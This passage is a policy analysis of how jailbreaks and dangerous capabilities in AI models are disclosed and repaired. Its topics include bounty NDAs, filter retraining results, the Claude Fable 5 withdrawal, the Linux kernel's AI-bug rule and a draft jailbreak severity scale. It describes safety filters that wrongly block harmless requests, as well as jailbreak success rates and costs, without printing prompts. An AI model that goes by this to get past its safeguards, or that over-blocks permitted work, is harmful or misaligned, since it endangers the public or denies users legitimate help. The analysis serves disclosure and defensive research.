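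Developers need this information, as they also told FLARE-AI's designers, but a formal reporting channel could collect it too. A form could include a field for the model version, or the feedback button could generate a reference number for the tester to include in a fuller report.

Google's point about training is more serious. If the remedy is to retrain the whole model, a jailbreak report is one more example among thousands, and Google may never be able to tell the finder that the problem is fixed. A company running a bounty also has to decide which reports are new. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the 2025 bounty, excluded issues the company already knew about from rewards. Two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same learned weakness, so it would be hard to tell whether the second is new. That would be a fair reason for not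 paying per bug, though Google did not give it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes need not take so long, and *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes a way to speed them up. The paper cites the poor record of attempts to make models resist every attack. In image recognition, a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought "limited progress". It proposes instead that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly build a defence against each kind they observe. Outside reports are valuable for this because they supply examples.

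Google and its critics may be talking about different fixes. Training a model to resist jailbreaks in general probably takes years, but a filter against one known family of jailbreaks can take much less time. An embargo could end once that filter is in place, provided it works well enough. Software vendors also publish workarounds that reduce a danger without removing the faulty code, such as advice to keep a vulnerable service off the public internet. Google therefore has a reasonable case against treating each jailbreak as a separate bug with its own reward, but a weaker one against a channel that acknowledges reports and tracks the response, and neither justifies keeping the finder silent.

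### Warning defenders when there is no patch

For dangerous capabilities, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different way to use the time before publication. Dual-use capabilities, such as skill at finding software vulnerabilities, can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The design, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, keeps CVD's finder and coordinator roles but replaces the vendor with a wider group of "defenders".

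A finder may be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports the capability to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which sorts the reports and passes them to working groups led by agencies that know the subject. CISA, for example, might lead on cyberattacks. Defenders outside government include the developer, other AI companies, and businesses such as DNA manufacturers. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

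They describe how this might work for a model that, partway through training, becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure:

1. The developer reports the result to the coordinator, which alerts CISA.
2. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model.
3. Government agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can patch them.
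4. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The example is hypothetical and rather optimistic, since it gives defenders a full year and assumes that operators install the patches. Some other responses are slower, such as governments developing rules for a whole technology, or DNA manufacturers learning to recognise dangerous sequences that do not resemble any known pathogen.

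An ordinary embargo and this proposal both limit who knows about a danger while somebody works on it. They differ mainly in how the secrecy ends. Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on the vendor, whereas O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders "maximal time" and set no date for telling the public. Their proposed deadlines would apply to developers' reports to the government. They cite a US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

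Without a publication date, the pressure to act has to come from legal duties and from the agencies themselves. That could work for cyber threats, which CISA is already responsible for handling. O'Brien and colleagues concede that no agency is clearly responsible for deception or for models that act autonomously. The coordinator might have to track these risks itself until it found a body better placed to handle them. A report could then stay secret in an office that could not act on it. O'Brien and colleagues also ask developers to be open about how long their responses take, and accept that finders who distrust the official route may go public too early.

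The proposal suggests when secrecy stops being useful. Defenders have extra time only while malicious people either do not know about the capability or cannot get access to a model that has it. Once they have both knowledge and access, hiding the danger from everyone else achieves little. For capabilities, this is a more sensible end point than a 90-day deadline. But officials could keep claiming that it had not been reached, so the coordinator should at least have to review the decision to maintain secrecy on a fixed date.

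The proposal would have strengthened reporting rules under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Parts of the design now exist separately. The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange covers dangerous capabilities, and FLARE-AI users can send reports to government agencies, according to Carnegie Mellon University. O'Brien and colleagues had found no protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, but California's SB 53 now protects some employees who warn the authorities.

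Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes closest to the cyber example, but a company runs it, and none of these schemes provides a federal coordinator supported by interagency working groups.

### Keeping quiet about the hazard itself

The sceptics are right that a fixed date for publishing every detail would be dangerous for universal jailbreaks and many capabilities, but it does not follow that testers should say nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework treats disclosure as a range of choices, from announcing a basic result to releasing a tool that anyone can use. It counts "sounding the alarm" as a benefit when defenders do not know about a problem. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as public oversight of research, so even an unfavourable security assessment would not settle whether to publish.

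In the master-key case, the method for deriving the key was the dangerous part. A landlord who knew only that the system was weak could still have put separate locks on the most important rooms. Businesses that use AI models are in a similar position, though many may not know they have a problem. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that too many organisations adopt AI without understanding its vulnerabilities, and that applying software disclosure policies would make them more aware of the danger.

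For a jailbreak in a hosted model, the high-level account that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose can be published fairly soon, because attackers would learn little from it. A new capability needs more caution. Once it became public that a model can break into power grids, thieves would know whose weights to steal and rival states would know that the goal was achievable. The capability's existence may then be the most sensitive part of the finding, and a longer public silence is justified.

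But that silence is useful only if the people who can reduce the danger know about the hazard. Under O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, the government and other defenders would be told first. An NDA that lets a tester speak only to the developer leaves the developer to decide whether they are told at all. If the sceptics are right that a developer cannot repair a hazard alone, such an NDA is harder to defend.

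## Whether fixes come in time and publication is then safe

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that once a company learns about a jailbreak, it "can usually implement a fix". FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, is more guarded in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It says that OpenAI and Google made fixes after it shared its findings, but that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution. Both statements can be true, because a developer can block a known attack without removing the weakness behind it. An embargo of a few weeks makes sense only if the block arrives in that time and then holds. Even then, publishing an account afterwards might help attackers more than it helps everyone else.

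### How quickly developers respond

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's test, published in May 2025, of filters trained on machine-written variants of known jailbreaks. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise by date, trained the filters on variants of the earlier half, and tested them on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days longer.

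Real attackers would be harder to stop. The people who wrote the later prompts never saw the new filters, so they could not look for gaps in them. All the prompts also came from one exercise, in which many participants probably tried similar ideas. The test is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly block attacks resembling those it has seen, but it cannot show how long a new filter would keep out a determined attacker.

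In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair Claude Fable 5, a model it had already released and then withdrawn after a US government order on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, which the company announced on 30 June had blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, tried the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

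This is better evidence than the 2025 test, because it concerns a deployed product and involved an outside tester. But Anthropic's newest model was off the market, so the company had a strong reason to hurry. A lone tester whose report reaches no government may wait much longer for a fix. The 99 per cent figure also covers only one technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

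In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said that the team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, though this had become much harder. Davies attributed the increased difficulty to developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance.

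Testers often measure resistance to jailbreaks in hours of expert effort. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who got the model to answer all eight questions took an estimated 50 hours on average. Such figures may overstate protection if attackers can automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These results don't measure how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, since a developer could fix every one within a day of hearing about it and still fail AISI's next test.

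Some developers are also slow to adopt defences that already exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found universal jailbreaks for two models, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. It found none for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

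Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. So the repair times of the best-defended companies are a poor guide to what a tester can expect from the rest. FAR.AI acknowledges that it tested only a sample of attacks and deliberately held some back, and its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that meeting its minimum standard does not guarantee a secure model. One round of tests also cannot show how fast developers fix weaknesses, although FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear.

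### Whether the repair lasts

Anthropic expects its filters to improve as it fixes more jailbreaks, because it has found that training against one category of attack can also stop entirely new ones. If that holds generally, each report makes the next jailbreak harder to find. But Anthropic also expects attackers to adapt, and it wrote in 2025 that the balance between improving filters and adapting attackers was not yet clear.

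A weakness can also survive into the next model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek may never have tried to block it, so this is better evidence of neglect than of a failed repair. The case suggests that testers should retry old jailbreaks on every new release, and it shows that publication alone does not make a developer act.

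Even if safeguards rarely fail, an attacker who keeps trying may get past them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the probability that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In two reports from November 2026, the figures for chemical weapons were 1.4 and 5.7 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts at 5.7 per cent, or about 50 at 1.4 per cent.

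In practice attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure and a developer may close the account after a few suspicious requests. One success is also far less useful than a universal jailbreak. Still, the calculation shows why a single failed retry is weak evidence that a fix works.

### What a repair costs other users

A developer could quickly stop most biology jailbreaks by making its model refuse to discuss biology. The time taken to fix a jailbreak therefore means little without knowing how many harmless requests the fix also blocks.

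In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained filters blocked more attacks but also more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless examples would probably reduce these errors, but if it did not, each new fix could block more harmless questions.

The filter added to Fable 5 also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not say how much more. Part of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

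Biologists were among those affected. Anthropic accepted a "high number of false positives" in biology because it thought misuse there could be catastrophic. When users objected to separate restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its filters to new threats. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's launch estimate that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure appears to include both justified and mistaken blocks, so it does not measure how much harmless work the filters stop.

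### What attackers learn from publication

Attackers can study software patches, yet the US government considers responsible disclosure clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", and Anthropic quotes this view with approval. When a developer repairs a hosted model, attackers have less to work from because they cannot download a patch and compare it with the old version. The greater danger is that they will try a published prompt on other models. The DeepSeek jailbreak worked on one model and its successor, and FAR.AI built some of its successful attacks from components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. So a fix by one developer does not make the full prompt safe to publish. Neither example shows that attackers would gain much from an account that left the prompt out.

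The danger of publishing a cyber jailbreak can fall with time. Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. There is little reason to keep a jailbreak secret if it only lets a model do what ordinary tools can already do.

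Secrecy also achieves less if other people are likely to find the same jailbreak, because one tester's silence then cannot hide it for long. Anthropic's case for its CBRN safeguards relies partly on such rediscovery. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak well before bounty participants, other red teamers and people who post jailbreaks online, and it could respond once it learned of the jailbreak. If rediscovery is unlikely, an attacker could use a private jailbreak for longer than Anthropic expects. Anthropic's report gives no rate of rediscovery, so readers cannot tell from it how likely rediscovery is.

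### Software embargoes under strain

AI has made rediscovery a pressing question in software too. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to an open-source security mailing list on 28 April 2026, Stanley (2026) wrote that the projects Stanley worked on faced a seemingly unending deluge of AI-assisted reports. Stanley was tempted to assume that any bug found by a language model would be easy for anyone to find, and to stop handling such bugs under embargo. Stanley also feared that AI companies might train on researchers' prompts and so help other users find the same bugs.

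A week later, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, proposed a firm rule that any security bug found by AI would count as public. He argued that a bug anyone can find with standard AI tools is not secret, and that handling it on a private list is "a waste of time for everybody involved", Tom's Hardware reported. People who report to a private list cannot see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed after two months of duplicate reports.

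Others thought this would help attackers. In *Documentation*, a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Peisach (2026) accepted that in theory anyone could find such a bug, but argued that announcing it attracts people who would never have looked. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, a vulnerability that had its own website before it had a patch. Peisach asked whether the new rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs.

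ROI AI (2026), writing from a company's sales address in the discussion Stanley had started, objected that public reports give attackers a roadmap and put maintainers under more time pressure. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the work of keeping an embargo can delay the patch. The embargo also protects nobody if an attacker finds the same bug with the same tool. In the same discussion, Alan Coopersmith pointed out that maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, seemed to share Stanley's view.

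The duplicate reports are evidence that different people find the same bugs, but they come only from people who report what they find. Nobody knows how many attackers find the same bugs and keep quiet. Some of the case against embargoes is also about workload, as Torvalds partly acknowledged when he mentioned the state of his inbox. A private list can be a poor way to handle thousands of reports even if the bugs on it are still secret.

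The kernel project adopted the rule in May, in new guidance for Linux 7.1 that Slashdot summarised in *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. They should mention that they have a reproducer, which shows how to trigger the bug, but should not publish it, and should let the maintainers ask for it privately. Anyone unsure whether a problem qualifies as a security bug should still report it privately.

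For bugs that are not yet public, the kernel team prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready. It will wait up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only so that others can test the fix and coordinate a large rollout. This period starts once there is a fix, whereas Project Zero counts its deadline from the report.

Even after the embargo ends, the kernel team won't publish a reporter's messages, exploit or identity without the reporter's permission. In Anthropic's CBRN bounty, by contrast, the tester needs the company's consent to publish. The kernel team also can't sign NDAs, because it is not a formal body.

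AI developers could not simply copy the kernel's rule, because outsiders cannot repair a hosted model, but they could still consider how likely others are to rediscover a flaw. If an automated toolkit can find a jailbreak for less than $300, a long embargo will probably hide it from customers more effectively than from attackers. A jailbreak that costs more than $14,000 to find may stay secret longer, so a longer embargo could be reasonable. In either case, a tester can follow the kernel's practice of announcing the problem but withholding the means to exploit it.

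### When repair takes years

Some weaknesses take years to repair even when everyone cooperates. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so vendors cannot patch them. Organisations have to replace the affected cryptography with post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

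That replacement was already under way, but slowly. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments' deadlines for adopting them run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems over, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

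Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their findings first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and set no date for publishing the details. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the companies and the government kept the findings private.

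On 2 December three federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Bitcoin's owners could not tell from the companies' statement whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind its signatures. Naming the algorithm would have helped organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

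Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess and limit the damage. But she distinguished caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research itself. Cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries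 will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument in support of their own testing. By the same argument, their secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If adversaries are likely to make similar discoveries, withholding the methods gives time for repairs but cannot replace them. The joint statement doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, so it is only suggestive evidence of rediscovery.

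Goldwasser wanted cryptography researchers involved alongside AI companies and security agencies. The joint statement describes close consultation with the government but does not mention outside cryptographers, who could check whether the secrecy is still justified.

The case supports withholding technical details for longer than 90 days when repair takes years. It also weakens the argument for complete silence, since the companies acknowledged the problem long before most organisations could fix it. The warning was useful because people could act on it without knowing the details, which was partly a matter of good timing. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said that the move to new algorithms was already in progress and that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). If no replacement had existed, the same announcement would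 have alarmed people without giving them much to do.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Developers already hold much of the evidence on repair times and on what happens after publication. The table lists the most useful measurements.

| Measurement | Who could collect it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the report, confirmation and fix for every jailbreak, including reports the developer rejected | Developers, with an outside audit | Whether repair within weeks is normal |
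| Success rates for the reported prompt and a fixed sample of variants, 30, 90 and 180 days after the fix and on each new model | Independent testers | Whether repairs last |
| Share of harmless requests blocked before and after each fix | Independent testers | What each repair costs other users |
| Share of jailbreaks that a second person reports, and the time between the two reports | Bounty programmes or a clearinghouse | How long a finding is likely to stay secret |
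| Attempts to use a jailbreak or its variants before and after publication | Developers, from their usage records | Whether publication helps attackers |

Independent testers have already built some of the tools for checking fixes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Repeating such a test after every fix would show whether safeguards were improving or only blocking the latest prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which could help show whether a fix also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

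Two teams working separately on the same model could estimate the rate of rediscovery. Suppose one team finds 40 jailbreaks and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team has rediscovered half of the first team's findings. With a method ecologists use to count animals, the estimated total number of jailbreaks would be 40 × 50 ÷ 20, or 100. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The teams would have to agree in advance on when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak.

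The effect of publication is harder to measure, because developers will naturally choose to publish the least dangerous cases. To avoid this bias, they could take moderately severe jailbreaks that have already been fixed, excluding any that involve CBRN, and publish a high-level account of each after either 30 or 180 days, chosen at random. They would compare how often people tried each jailbreak, or a close variant, during the months when only some of the accounts were public. If attempts rose no faster for the jailbreaks announced early, developers would have little reason to keep testers silent after a fix. A clearly faster rise would justify a longer embargo on the account as well as on the prompt.

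## Who judges severity and who must be told

An experiment on publishing moderately severe jailbreaks would need an agreed way to rate severity. Developers and governments had no such method in June 2026, when a dispute over one finding led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, for more than two weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to everyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

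SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises Anthropic's launch documents, which disclosed weaknesses in the safeguards. The documents described a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts, in which participants found no universal jailbreak but did find two that worked on particular tasks. They also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards on single questions within a few hours. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step work, but not to complete long attacks. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the US government of the release several times and the government had not objected.

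Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots. Anthropic denied the claim, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic concluded that some of the posted outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

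Part of this disagreement was about the meaning of "jailbreak". The usual definition includes any prompt that gets past a model's trained refusals, even if the separate filters still hold. Anthropic reserved the term for something more serious, so an argument about severity became an argument about whether a jailbreak existed. By 30 June Anthropic was using the broader definition, and it classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as "minor".

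Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, made the finding that led to the withdrawal. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on this. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury Secretary.

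Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user that night. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

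Over the next two weeks Anthropic built a filter against the reported technique, and government researchers tested it. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

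### What the two sides still dispute

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". However, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it described the vulnerabilities in that report as minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

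Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

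The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of severity, but it is thin. Moussouris, a disclosure expert who objects to NDAs in bug bounties, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She also told The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2026), that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" for defence. Anthropic was not paying her, but it had chosen her and given her the report. Amazon has said less about severity. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business praised the "even stronger guardrails" on the returning model but did not rate the original finding.

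Anthropic's own rules also complicate its account. They list exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's filters should block, so the filters apparently should have blocked the code in Amazon's report. But if weaker models could write the same code, getting it from Fable 5 gave an attacker very little. Both points can be true, and without a shared severity scale, each side could stress the one that suited it.

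Anthropic told officials on the day of the order that other models could do the same. They had no agreed rule for how much that mattered, and no neutral body to check the claim. There was also no coordinator to receive the finding, so Amazon telephoned senior officials about it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the developer would normally have received a written report first and had a known period to respond.

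Even a better procedure might not have prevented the order. Axios describes the episode as part of a long-running conflict between the Trump administration and Anthropic, and officials who distrust a company may not accept its severity scores.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A scale helps developers and governments decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response. They have to choose because developers cannot stop every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt.

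The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
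| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

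If capability gain is 0, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

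Graders may use their judgement to raise the calculated severity level but not to lower it. Anthropic lists possible reasons for raising it, such as a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix or one that becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw. A single output can also justify a higher level, for instance a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how these rules work together. Suppose that in December 2021 a jailbreak had got a model to find that bug and nothing else, and that, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find it. Capability gain would be high, but breadth would be 0 because the technique works on only one vulnerability. The total could therefore be misleadingly low for such a widespread bug, and the grader could raise the level to correct this. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak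 would have a capability gain of 0 and the grader would stop at CJS-0.

### How secrecy changes the rating

The table extends the example by comparing a secret technique with a published one.

| | December 2021, technique secret | December 2021, technique posted online | Today, technique posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the technique | Same as when secret | Not scored |
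| Discoverability | 0 | Maximum | Not scored |
| Calculated result | Lower total | Higher total, and perhaps a higher level | CJS-0 |

Publishing a working technique raises discoverability from 0 to the maximum, even though the model's capabilities stay the same. This makes the finding more severe by the scale's definition, which is a sound reason to withhold the technique. An account that described only the kind of harm, the affected model and the dates of the report and fix would hardly affect discoverability.

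The same axis could penalise testers who cooperate. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, and a jailbreak reported confidentially will score lower than the same one posted on X. The developer may then take longer to fix it, which gives an impatient tester a reason to publish. The low score is also accurate only if nobody else has found the technique, which the developer usually cannot know. Developers could avoid both problems by giving each report two scores, one for the present situation and one for the situation if the technique leaked, and using the second to set the repair deadline.

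Capability gain matters for how long secrecy should last. SC Media reported that Anthropic, when announcing its plans for Fable 5, predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to 12 months. If that is right, many cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 will give attackers little extra capability by the middle of 2027, and an NDA with no end date would outlast the danger. The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of grading but sets no schedule for regrading. A contract could require the developer to rescore a finding every few months and release the tester from secrecy about the technique once capability gain reached 0.

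One weakness of this test is that a rival's poor safeguards could lower the score. If two models were equally easy to jailbreak, each developer could point to the other and claim its own jailbreak added nothing. A fairer baseline would count only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic applied that standard on 12 June, when it said other public models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without a bypass.

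The scale also covers only cyber misuse, so none of this would justify releasing instructions for CBRN weapons.

### What software scoring suggests

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, as the kind of standard that AI lacks. CVSS gave vendors, security staff and regulators a common way to describe severity. According to Resilient Cyber, problems arose when organisations used the scores to decide what to fix first. A theoretical severity score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a bug or can reach the affected machine. CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal patching deadlines with a decision framework that takes these factors into account. Another system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given bug in the next 30 days.

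The CJS scale avoids some of this trouble, because capability gain and discoverability both reflect conditions outside the model. But it doesn't account for where a model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. A business would have to adjust the rating for its own use, and experience with CVSS suggests most will not.

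CVSS users can lower a score to account for circumstances, whereas judgement can only raise a CJS level. The CJS rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result, but it will sometimes leave a harmless finding rated too high.

Other jailbreak scales can rate the same finding differently. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the bounty operator 0DIN describes one that gives a score out of 10 based on the share of vendors affected (weighted 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), flexibility across subjects (0.3) and the danger of the outputs (0.3). Suppose a jailbreak gets full marks for flexibility and danger but affects only one of five vendors and one of ten models. Its score is 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. If it worked on every model tested, it would score 10. On the CJS scale, wide reach could lower the rating, because a jailbreak adds less to an attacker's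 abilities if other available models already give the same help.

A coordinator would want both measures, because 0DIN's score helps show how many companies need a warning, while a CJS level is meant to show how much one jailbreak adds to the danger.

### Who does the grading

Anyone with an adequate description of a software bug can calculate its CVSS score and challenge the vendor's score. A jailbreak covered by an NDA does not get this outside check. In the paid bounties, the developer grades the submission, and the tester may not be free to show it to anyone else.

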